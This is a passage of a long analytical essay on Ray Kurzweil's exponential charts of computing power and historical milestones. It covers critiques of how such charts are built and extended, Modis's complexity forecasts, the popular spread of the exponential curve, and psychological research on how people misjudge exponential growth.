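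In his latest book, Kurzweil is more cautious about the outcome, writing that humanity's survival is in question if people fail to manage the dangers of AI and biotechnology. But he shows no doubt about the trend itself, which he expects to continue after transistors reach their physical limits.

### The chart after 2005

The clearest test of the chart is Kurzweil's own updated version. In the 2024 book, he plots the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023 and calls the result a "roughly straight line". He no longer describes the upward bend that had surprised him in 2001. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, or a doubling every 16 months. His old formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, roughly 20 times what he reports.

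An 11,200-fold improvement is still very large, but the shortfall matters because Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. The formula has it falling to 11 months by 2023, and Kurzweil had already put it at one year in 2001. His figures now give 16 months. He pointed out in 2001 that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years and also run them twice as fast, for a fourfold gain. The most likely cause of the shortfall is that the speed gains from smaller transistors ended around 2005, when chips became too hot to keep getting faster in this way. Most processors have run at a few billion cycles per second since.

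Independent figures show slower growth than Kurzweil's. The research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their arithmetic speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's chart shows only the best machine of each period, which partly explains the difference.

The result also depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's best graphics card for home computers cost $1,599 in October 2022, and its successor cost $1,999 in January 2025. The new card gave only about 1% more speed per dollar for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but twice as much for the type of calculation that Nvidia advertises for AI. Most of that gain came from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones.

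Kurzweil said in 2001 that computers would mainly do simple, undemanding calculations like those in neural networks, so the AI figure is the fairer comparison with his forecast. In 2000 prices, the 2025 card performed about 3 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second for $1,000. The formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶, or 17 times as many. The card was roughly four years behind the forecast on this measure, and more than eight years behind in 32-bit arithmetic. Both comparisons favor Kurzweil, because they leave out the price of the rest of the computer.

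Kurzweil also compares a 1959 computer that performed 100,000 operations a second with a Google "virtual machine" that performed 26 billion billion in 2023. Google gave that figure for a whole supercomputer with thousands of processors, so it reflects the size of the biggest systems more than the computing power a dollar buys.

### The forecasts and present AI

Kurzweil's dated forecasts had mixed results, as the following examples from 2001 and 2005 show.

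| Forecast | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer with the brain's capacity of 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Japan's K computer reached it in 2011 |
| The same capacity for $1,000 | About 2020 to 2023 | Still out of reach in January 2025 |
| Computers that read and understand text by themselves | 2010s | Language models began to do this well at the end of the decade |
| A drug that lets people eat freely without gaining weight | 2010 to 2015 | Effective weight-loss drugs arrived in 2021, but they work mainly by reducing appetite |
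| A detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 | Not achieved |
| Nanotechnology that makes almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | Nothing close to this exists |

Kurzweil was better at forecasting computers than biology or manufacturing, but even his poor forecasts were sometimes better than other people's. At a 2003 conference, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted a weight-loss drug in fifty years, and Kurzweil predicted one in five to ten. The drugs arrived after eighteen years and by a different biological route from the one Kurzweil had in mind.

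Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI has gained the most support. He has predicted since 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and for a time it was as early as 2026.

In an experiment published in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI model at the same time. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of cases when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. Kurzweil's own bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor is much harder for a machine to win, because each judge interviews every candidate for two hours. But machines could hold a convincing conversation before Kurzweil's deadline, although many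 experts in 2005 considered that ability decades away.

The success of this forecast does not confirm the reasoning behind it. Kurzweil called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling way to get the software. He also suggested that computers might read all the world's literature and learn from it, which is much closer to what happened. $1,000 computers fell behind his schedule, but AI companies spent far more than $1,000 on computing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, more than 100,000 times the budget on Kurzweil's chart.

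## Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones, 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil's chart of computing power covers about a century, but his other well-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", starts with the origin of life. He printed an early version of it in his 2001 essay and several more in *The Singularity Is Near*. Unlike the computing chart, which shows a physical quantity, it shows the time between events that somebody considered important, so its shape depends on who chose the events and when.

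### What the axes measure

Both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil's own selection runs from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, to mammals, upright walking, agriculture, writing, printing, the telephone and the personal computer. By his dates, cells appeared two billion years after life began, while the World Wide Web followed the personal computer by fourteen years. The points lie near a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

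Kurzweil infers that evolution has accelerated continually and that technology took over smoothly from biology, as his law of accelerating returns requires. He also writes that order and complexity grow exponentially in these charts, but a straight line means something else when the time axis is logarithmic too. If τ is the age of an event and Δ is the gap before the next one, a line at 45 degrees has the formula

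Δ = c · τ

where c is a constant fraction. The number of events per year therefore grows hyperbolically, and it becomes infinite at the date from which the author of the chart counts backwards.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, confirmed this shape with a list of 28 milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Modis. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term history in Moscow, found that the number of milestones per year was close to

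2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. Each gap is thus about half the time remaining until 2029. The fit scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

That score is less impressive than it looks. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that a chart with two logarithmic axes makes large deviations look small. Kurzweil's axes cover about nine powers of ten, so doubling a gap moves its point by only a thirtieth of the chart's height. Even if the gaps typically missed the line by a factor of two, the score would still be about 0.99. The gap after an event also can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list has already happened, so no point can lie above the diagonal.

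### How a steady pace can produce the line

Suppose that one important event happens every ten years, with no acceleration. People remember recent events in detail and older ones only in outline, so a historian writing in 2000 lists the events of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years ago, and so on, or about three events for every tenfold step back in time. A historian writing in 1900 follows the same rule.

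| Event on the list of 2000 | Event on the list of 1900 | Age when listed | Gap before the next listed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 620 | 1,280 years | 640 years |
| 1360 | 1260 | 640 years | 320 years |
| 1680 | 1580 | 320 years | 160 years |
| 1840 | 1740 | 160 years | 80 years |
| 1920 | 1820 | 80 years | 40 years |
| 1960 | 1860 | 40 years | 20 years |
| 1980 | 1880 | 20 years | 10 years |

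Every gap is half the event's age, so both lists give a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Continuing the first list gives gaps of 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, with infinitely many events before 2000. Continuing the second gives infinitely many events before 1900. The two years are significant only because the lists were written then.

The result doesn't depend on choosing exactly these events. If people remember k events for each tenfold step, evenly spread on a logarithmic timeline, then

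Δ = τ · (1 − 10^(−1/k))

The expression in brackets is constant, so the gap is always proportional to the age. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derived this proportionality and argued that list makers naturally space events this way when they want to cover a very long period and still include recent news. In the post's example, a person in 1600 would have listed as many great events from the previous century as people now list from the twentieth, but a modern author reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation".

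Modis's 28 milestones follow the rule closely. The eight tenfold steps between 100 years ago and 10 billion years ago contain 24 milestones, an average of three per step, and each step has two to four. With k equal to 3, the formula gives gaps of 54% of an event's age, close to what Korotayev found.

This doesn't prove that the pace of change was steady. Technology clearly changes faster than species do, and Technology Liberation Front accepts that progress has been faster recently than it was thousands of years ago. The blog that published the 2006 derivation had also suggested population growth as a real cause of part of the pattern, since more people make more discoveries. But a steady pace and a rapidly accelerating one can both produce Kurzweil's line, so the line can't show which occurred.

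In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and finding that the singularity was due that year. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) recalled an example from his own childhood. He listed the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle and the movements that followed in quick succession in the 1960s. Plotted on a graph, these events would have pointed to a singularity of social progress in about 1969.

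### Kurzweil's objection to extending the line

Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before he published it. In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Drum largely agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI, but asked why the singularity was still forty years away if the chart was right.

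Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on two logarithmic axes, and that the line on his chart only showed past acceleration. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, repeated the point to Kelly and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said a forecast should plot the gaps against ordinary calendar time, as he had done with the adoption times of the telephone, television and other inventions.

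He was right that this chart cannot give a future date, since even the present lies infinitely far to the right on its horizontal axis. But that makes "Countdown to Singularity" a strange title. If the pace of events were heading for infinity in 2045, each gap would be about half the time left until then, so the line on a chart drawn in 2000 would level off at around 22 years instead of continuing straight down towards zero. His reply also does not answer the objection about memory, which concerns the past acceleration he still claimed.

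The calendar-time chart doesn't support the milestone chart either. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the time between major technical changes was halving every decade. If that rate had held for a century, the fourteen-year gap after the personal computer would correspond to a gap of about 14,000 years in the 1870s. Kurzweil avoids this absurd result by saying that the acceleration used to be slower, but then the ten-year figure gives no information about most of the milestone chart.

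Korotayev's date of 2029 comes from a slight levelling of this kind in Modis's data. The date depends mainly on the last gap, the 45 years between a milestone dated 1950 and the Internet in 1995. Adding a single milestone in 1975, such as the personal computer, would move the best-fitting date to about 2010. Korotayev reads the date as a sign that the pace of global development will peak and then slow down, and he does not expect infinite change in 2029.

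### Do independent lists remove the bias?

Lanier asked in 2000 whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil (2001) answered in *One Half of an Argument* that adding more points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether any calculating device from 1901 could compete with one from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can check their speed and price, but it doesn't help with historical events, which have no agreed measure of importance.

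Kurzweil gave a better answer in *The Six Epochs*. He combined fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose "cosmic calendar" compresses the history of the universe into one year. The lists differed in their dates and events, so the points formed a thick band, but the band followed the same line. Reason's *Faster Than A Speeding Nanobot* describes Kurzweil using these outside lists in a talk at Harvard Business School to answer the charge of cherry-picking.

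The agreement does answer that charge, because Kurzweil's personal taste is very unlikely to have produced a line that other people's lists also followed. But combining lists removes only the errors that differ from one author to another. If one author dates the first mammals too early and another dates them too late, the errors partly cancel in the average. If all fifteen authors remember the twentieth century in more detail than the twelfth, the average will have the same bias, and adding more lists by modern authors won't remove it.

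The lists were also not all independent. Modis, who assembled much of the data, wrote in 2012 that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, which he added himself. The other lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with its own dates.

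Korotayev cites a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled from entirely different sources. It gives a singularity in 2027, two years from the date for Modis's list. Korotayev takes this as evidence of a real regularity, and notes that von Foerster's population formula reaches infinity at almost the same time. But Panov presented his analysis in 2003, within about a year of Modis's first publication. Because both men were looking back from about the same time, a bias towards recent events would give them nearly the same singularity date.

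The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected such a bias in a series of his own. He had arranged 40,000 years of history so that each interval between great events was half as long as the one before, and the series converged around 2040. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he asked whether the convergence was just a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes a possible rule behind it, that people and history books give equal space to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. A proper test would compare lists written in different centuries. If each list converges on the time it was written, the convergence comes from how people compile the lists.

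### Modis turns the gaps into complexity

Modis used the same milestones to argue against a singularity. He had collected 302 events and sorted them into time bins, with longer bins for earlier periods. The events formed 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. Lengthening the bins in this way makes even spacing on a logarithmic scale more likely. Two events a thousand years apart can count as separate milestones if they are recent, but they fall into the same bin if they happened a hundred million years ago.

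Modis then needed a number for the change that each milestone brought. He defined its importance as that change multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is that importance and ΔT is the time until the next milestone, the added change or complexity is

ΔC = I / ΔT

This measure is the reciprocal of the value on Kurzweil's vertical axis, so it depends only on how soon the next milestone followed, not on the event itself. By this measure the milestone of about 1950, which includes the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, brought seven times as much change as the Renaissance. Because 1.9 billion years passed between the origin of life and the next milestone, the 1950 milestone also ranks as 42 million times as much change as the origin of life, which few biologists would accept.

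Modis fitted two curves to these values, plotting them by milestone number instead of date. In the exponential version, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much change as the last. Each gap between milestones is therefore about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. By 2022 there would be a new milestone every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later. In the logistic version, total change follows an S-curve, so the change per milestone rises and falls in a bell shape. It peaked in the 1990s, and the gaps grow longer after that.

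| Milestone | Exponential forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The logistic curve fitted slightly better, mainly because the exponential overshot the last data point. Modis admitted that this was a weak argument and put more weight on the forecasts. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2022) reported that none of the five milestones in the exponential forecast had appeared. Milestones as important as the Internet or the transistor would have been hard to miss if they had arrived every six days. But their absence counts against only one extrapolation of the list. Kurzweil had already refused to extend the line, and his own date for the Singularity was 2045.

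The logistic forecast soon failed as well. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) decided that AI had become the next milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. The gap since the Internet was 28 years, while the exponential had predicted 14 and the logistic curve 38. The logistic forecast was closer, but the gap was shorter than the previous one of 45 years, so by Modis's own measure change was still speeding up. He nevertheless kept the bell-shaped curve and moved his forecast for the following milestone from 2078 to between 2050 and 2052.

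His method also gives dates for future milestones but little guidance about what they will be, because it fits very different events equally well. The Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer had ended his list with two future events, environmental devastation and the disappearance of humans. Modis noted in 2022 that these could be the milestones of 2033 and 2078. He thought a more positive possibility was a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and related fields, followed by teleportation or the creation of life.

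Modis understood the problem of fading memory better than most of Kurzweil's critics. Somebody told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He wrote in 2012 that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He later recalled that the book's editor had vehemently objected to this passage.

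In 2025 he answered his own objection by arguing that the most important events should survive in memory. His forecasts, he added, depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything comparable. This addresses forgotten events but not separate events merged into one milestone. His Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, the European discovery of America and the scientific method, which developed over more than a century. A historian in 1650 might have counted them as three milestones. The milestones of 1900 and 1950 are separate, although they are only fifty years apart.

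The new sources in the 2025 version don't solve this problem. Modis added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model is trained on what people have written, mostly in recent decades, so its output probably reflects their view of which events matter. Several eminent scientists also contributed, but they saw his list first and each suggested only one or two additions.

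### Spaceflight and other missing events

World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* objects that Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer but not spaceflight or the Moon landing. The chart also leaves out aircraft, nuclear weapons, mass extinctions and the evolutionary lines that did not lead to humans. Modis's list does include Sputnik, the aeroplane and the asteroid collision that helped end the age of dinosaurs. But every event on Kurzweil's chart leads towards human beings and their computers, so the chart shows the history of one path that he picked after seeing where it ended.

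Leaving out one event hardly affects the line. If the computer dates from 1945 and the personal computer from 1976, the gap between them is 31 years. Adding the first satellite in 1957 and the Moon landing in 1969 splits it into gaps of 12, 12 and 7 years. On Kurzweil's axes, the computer's point drops by less than half a power of ten, and the line looks almost as straight as before. Critics therefore can't refute the chart by naming an event he forgot. But this doesn't help Kurzweil much, because an author could add or remove many events to suit a theory and still get much the same line.

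The choice of subject has a larger effect. Lanier described how an opponent of NASA's budget could list events from Sputnik through the Moon landings and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, to suggest that space exploration was coming to an end. Lanier didn't think this was a meaningful forecast, but he considered it essentially similar to Kurzweil's argument.

### A line that starts before the Earth

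Extending a logarithmic chart into the past can produce equally surprising results. In *Life Before Earth* (2013), the geneticist Alexei Sharov and the theoretical biologist Richard Gordon plotted the complexity of genomes against the time when different groups of organisms first appeared. They measured complexity by the length of functional DNA, leaving out repeated stretches, and found that it doubled about every 376 million years. They extended the line back to a single pair of DNA letters and reached 9.7 billion years ago, plus or minus 2.5 billion years. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and reached the planet later.

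Sharov and Gordon's chart avoids the main fault of Kurzweil's. Biologists can measure the length of DNA, and the time axis is linear, so a straight line means exponential growth and the present has no special position. But Sharov and Gordon also had to choose what to count. They used only functional DNA because some single-celled organisms have far more total DNA than humans. The growth rate also depends on the choice of organisms. Based on the largest known genomes in each group, they calculated a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Like Kurzweil, they drew their main line through the groups that had advanced furthest by the chosen measure.

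They also extended the line much further than their data allow. More than half of it covers time before the Earth existed, for which they had no organisms to plot. To justify assuming a steady rate over that period, Sharov and Gordon argued that each new biological function takes a long time to develop by trial and error, and that the earliest life lacked the molecular machinery that later organisms use to copy themselves accurately. If anything, they expected evolution to have started more slowly. Other biologists had proposed the opposite, that the first organisms evolved unusually fast because they had no competition.

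The disagreement is over a fairly modest change in speed. Sharov and Gordon put the genome of a bacterium at about 500,000 letter pairs, which takes 19 doublings from a single pair. Fitting these doublings into the first 500 million years after the Earth cooled would require complexity to double every 26 million years, about 14 times as fast as on their line. They rejected such a rapid start, yet they estimated that the complexity of human abilities, with the help of language, books and computers, now doubles about every 20 years, which is 19 million times as fast as their line.

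## How the curve became a common image, and how people read it, 2005 to 2024

Many more people saw Kurzweil's charts than read his explanations of how he had made them. After 2005 the rising curve became a stock picture in talks, business books and blog posts, often drawn without any data. During the pandemic in 2020, almost everyone saw curves of the same shape, and psychologists tested how well people understood them. The results support part of Kurzweil's claim that people underestimate exponential growth, but they also show that changing the vertical axis can lead people to overestimate it.

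### From lecture slides to a stick figure

Kurzweil showed his charts at the TED conference in February 2005, seven months before *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and in many later talks. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, an unaccredited institution at a NASA research centre in California. It taught short courses to entrepreneurs and executives, mainly on how to recognise and use technologies that were improving exponentially.

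The investor Steve Jurvetson, a friend of Kurzweil's, had posted an updated copy of the computing chart online by 2009 and called it the most important chart in the technology business. He later extended it to 2016, and its seven newest points were all Nvidia processors. One card cost $1,200 and performed 11 trillion operations a second, which he judged to be exactly on the line. Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives five to seven times as much computing power as that for the same year, depending on whether one adjusts the price for inflation, but the gap is hard to see on a logarithmic axis. Another copy of the chart, credited to Kurzweil and his company, is on Wikimedia Commons, where anyone may reuse it.

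Business writers took over the word "exponential" and loosened its meaning. In 2014 Salim Ismail, the first executive director of Singularity University, published *Exponential Organizations* with two co-authors. They defined such an organisation as one whose impact is at least ten times that of its peers because it uses accelerating technologies well. But a company that stays ten times as productive as its rivals is growing at the same rate as they are. OpenExO's marketing page *The Curve of the Modern World* advertises "20 Gutenberg Moments", Ismail's phrase for changes as large as the one that followed the printing press. It lists AI next to hypersonic travel and the colonisation of space. Measured trends in AI were steep, but the speed of passenger travel had barely changed in half a century.

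The best-known popular version is a cartoon in Urban (2015), *The AI Revolution*, published on the blog Wait But Why on 22 January. It shows a stick figure on a graph of human progress over time, with no numbers on either axis. The line is almost flat behind the figure and nearly vertical just ahead of it. A second drawing leaves out everything to the right of the figure, because nobody can see the future, and the figure's surroundings look ordinary.

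Within two weeks, Kottke (2015) recommended the post on a popular blog, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. The futurist Gerd Leonhard reposted the drawings in March under the heading *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015). Knowledge at Wharton names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of Wait But Why.

Dashorst (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, picked out the passage in which Urban says that people think linearly when they should think exponentially. Urban compares three ways to forecast the next thirty years. A forecaster can expect as much progress as in the last thirty years, multiply today's rate by thirty, or assume that the rate keeps rising. If the rate doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil assumed, the three methods give about 13, 30 and 101 years of progress at today's rate. The arithmetic is right, but the evidence for the ten-year doubling is weak,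 and the cartoon doesn't provide any more evidence for it.

The curve reached its largest audience during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and many other outlets published daily charts of cases and deaths on linear or logarithmic scales. Millions of people who had never heard of a technological singularity learned from these charts what a doubling time was.

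### Why this picture?

Szemes (2023), in *Az idővonal felemelkedése* ("The Rise of the Timeline"), traces the line chart to the *Commercial and Political Atlas*, which William Playfair, a Scottish engineer and writer, published in 1786. Joseph Priestley had drawn the lives of famous people as horizontal bars on a timeline in 1765. Playfair added a vertical axis for a quantity such as imports, so that readers could see from the slope of the line how fast the quantity was changing. His contemporaries understood the new charts without much trouble.

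Szemes suggests that such charts helped to form the modern idea of time as a continuous movement towards an open future that people can plan. They also encouraged forecasting, because a line that reaches the right-hand edge looks as if it could continue. Early charts suggested steady advance more than recurring cycles, perhaps because their data covered too short a period to show long cycles. It is hard to prove that charts changed how people thought about history. Some of Playfair's rising lines also showed the interest on the national debt and the cost of the army, which few readers would have called progress.

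Simplicity explains why people like line charts in general, but not why the curve became the popular picture, since a straight line on a logarithmic scale is simpler. Perhaps the curve persuades people because it looks like data, though a chart's scientific appearance may matter less than people assume. In a 2014 experiment, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink found that 97% of readers believed a drug worked when a simple graph accompanied the text, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text, although the graph added no information. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the experiment four times and found little or no effect.

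The viewer's place on the curve is a better explanation, because it applies to this curve in particular. A linear chart of any exponential puts the steep part next to the most recent date, which makes the viewer's own time look exceptional. *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* criticizes the stock version, which labels the past slow, the future fast and the present a turning point. Urban's cartoon goes further by dismissing the viewer's sense that life is changing slowly, on the grounds that it would feel that way just before the upturn. But it would feel the same if no upturn were coming, so the feeling isn't evidence for either future.

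The picture is also useful to people who want money or attention. A venture capitalist needs a few investments to grow enormously, and a business school for executives needs a reason for them to enrol now. People who fear AI use the same curve. *The people who predicted exponential/escalating advancement in AI were always right*, an entry in a contest for short arguments about AI safety, links to Urban's post and argues that AI gets smarter faster every year, so only a finite number of years remain before it becomes too smart. Steady linear progress would also reach any given level in a finite number of years, so the exponential adds urgency but isn't needed for the conclusion.

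These interests explain why the picture spread, but not where it came from, since Heinlein had drawn it decades before there was an industry to promote. Most likely, the image was memorable because it put viewers at the point where the curve turns upward, and investors, teachers and campaigners then had good reasons to keep showing it.

### A line that leaves out the decisions

A curve of progress plotted against time seems to rise because time passes. The chart leaves out the engineers, budgets and laws that moved each point, which makes it easy to treat the next point as certain. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this habit of argument among people who expect AI to transform society. It distinguishes a strong position, that the transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, that it is likely. Fisher and Severini give Kurzweil, who called the Singularity humanity's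 "destiny", as the leading example of the strong position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weak one, because he makes the outcome depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible.

Vinge had taken the strong position in a 1983 article. As Fisher and Severini recount, he thought people could be surer that the singularity would come than of how, which he called "not important". By 1993 he also expected it because so much depends on having superhuman machines first that people will stop at nothing to build them. Fisher and Severini point out that such a belief can help make itself true. A company or government that is certain somebody will build the technology has a strong reason to build it first, much as chip makers helped make Moore's law come true.

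Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over AI's future is mainly philosophical and has more to do with how people read history than with the machines. That is a fair description of the dispute over forecasts for 2045, but it fits forecasts for the next year or two less well, because measurements soon show whether they were right.

Most accounts of the singularity overlook a forerunner, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration", based on the regular doubling of coal output. He extended it to thought in a 1909 essay, which supposed that the length of each phase, in years, was the square root of the length of the previous one. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years from 1600, the electrical phase after it would last about 17 years and the final one about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century,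 the limit would move to about 2025.

The rule is arbitrary because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives 60 months, or five years instead of 17. Adams would have reached a much earlier date for the end of history if he had used months.

### Is it the iconic image of the century?

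The exponential chart is harder to recognise as an icon of the twenty-first century than the mushroom cloud was of the twentieth, because its meaning depends on its labels. Most people know what a mushroom cloud means without a caption, but an unlabelled exponential curve could show computing power, world population, government debt or infections. A photograph of a mushroom cloud also records an explosion that took place, while the dramatic part of Urban's drawing lies in the future.

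The climate "hockey stick" is a closer match. In 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a reconstruction of average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere over the past thousand years, based mainly on tree rings, corals and ice cores. The line falls slightly for nine centuries and then rises sharply in the twentieth. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change printed it prominently in its 2001 report, and people who rejected the panel's conclusions attacked the graph.

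The hockey stick and the exponential curve both have a long flat part and a steep end, but the turn in the hockey stick marks a real event, when falling temperatures began to rise. Extending the chart would not change the date of that turn, whereas the apparent turn in an exponential moves as the chart is extended. Mann's chart could also be tested, unlike a curve drawn without numbers. It showed the margin of error as a grey band, and critics attacked its data and statistics in detail, which led other scientists to test it with new reconstructions.

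To support the claim about the century, researchers could show unlabelled images to people in several countries and ask what each one means. They could also count how often newspapers, textbooks and cartoonists reproduce the curve, and check whether they explain it. The available evidence is much thinner. A commenter counted more than 86,000 views of Jurvetson's copy of the computing chart, but another of his pictures had drawn over 300,000. The pandemic charts reached far more people, but those people read them as showing the spread of a disease. The rising curve is the standard image of technological acceleration among people who work in technology or write about it, but it is unknown whether anyone else reads it that way.

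### How people extend a rising curve

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that most forecasters have an "intuitive linear" view of progress and therefore expect too little. The general complaint is much older. Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite a medieval Arabic version of the story about wheat on a chessboard, with one grain on the first square and double the number on each square after it. The total is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. The physicist Albert Bartlett gave a lecture on exponential growth more than 1,700 times. TeleGeography's *Is This the Greatest Shortcoming of the Human Race?* takes its title from his remark that humanity's greatest failing is its inability to understand the exponential function. Bartlett was warning that growth in population and energy use has to stop, while Kurzweil used the same weakness to argue that growth in technology would go further than people thought.

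People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a weakness psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend a series of rising figures by intuition. Teichman and Zamir report that 90% of the estimates were less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it.

A series from *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 paper by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, shows how hard it is to extrapolate exponential growth. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If the pattern continues, it reaches 22,026 in 1980. Wagenaar and Timmers found that people did much better with falling series. When a similar index starts at 22,026 and falls to 403 in 1975, the correct answer for 1980 is 3, which is easier to believe.

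People do not simply draw a straight line. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, which the same two researchers published in 1978, sums up the earlier results in a small model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b in each period, people continue it with the factor

α · e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. Their forecasts are still exponential, but much too slow. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, somebody who watches a quantity double five times expects it to double only once in the next five periods. For the index above, b is 1, and the model gives about 400 in 1980. Anyone who just added the last year's rise of 93 five more times would get 613. In this case the typical guess is even lower than a linear forecast. Showing people more data points did not help, according to the 1978 paper.

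Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the increasingly cited 1975 experiment seriously flawed and treats it as a reminder that even experienced researchers can underestimate exponential dynamics. However, later studies with other methods found the same bias. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones, especially when the points were noisy.

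*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans early in the pandemic, in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They overestimated the early numbers and underestimated the later ones, so the growth looked almost linear in their guesses. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

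The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, participants who read three sentences explaining that cases doubled every three days made more realistic guesses about recent growth. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Participants who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed in one step. In both studies, the corrected group also supported social distancing more. Lammers and colleagues report the statistical significance of that increase but not its size.

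The bias is strong, but it can be reduced. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found that it shrinks considerably when people are given doubling times instead of growth rates. Merely knowing about the bias does not help. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which between 83% and 91% of participants expected other people to underestimate the growth in cases, and then underestimated it themselves.

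### Linear against logarithmic charts

Trials from 2020 onward had conflicting results on whether a logarithmic scale corrects the bias. It should in principle, because it turns an exponential curve into a straight line, which people are good at extending.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, recruited 122 volunteers through social media and explained logarithmic scales to them. The volunteers saw 20 charts, each showing the first 20 days of an invented epidemic, and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Average growth ranged from 31% to 38% a day. Estimates were lowest on linear charts whose vertical axis went up to 10,000 cases, because the first 20 days occupied only the bottom of the chart and looked flat. On logarithmic charts, the upper limit of the axis made no difference.

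Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) recommended the opposite in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed 2,074 Americans the country's death toll up to 18 April 2020, half on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one, and asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. They repeated the question with an invented infection and then asked for a forecast one week ahead. People who saw the linear chart did better every time. Those who saw the logarithmic chart tended to forecast too many deaths.

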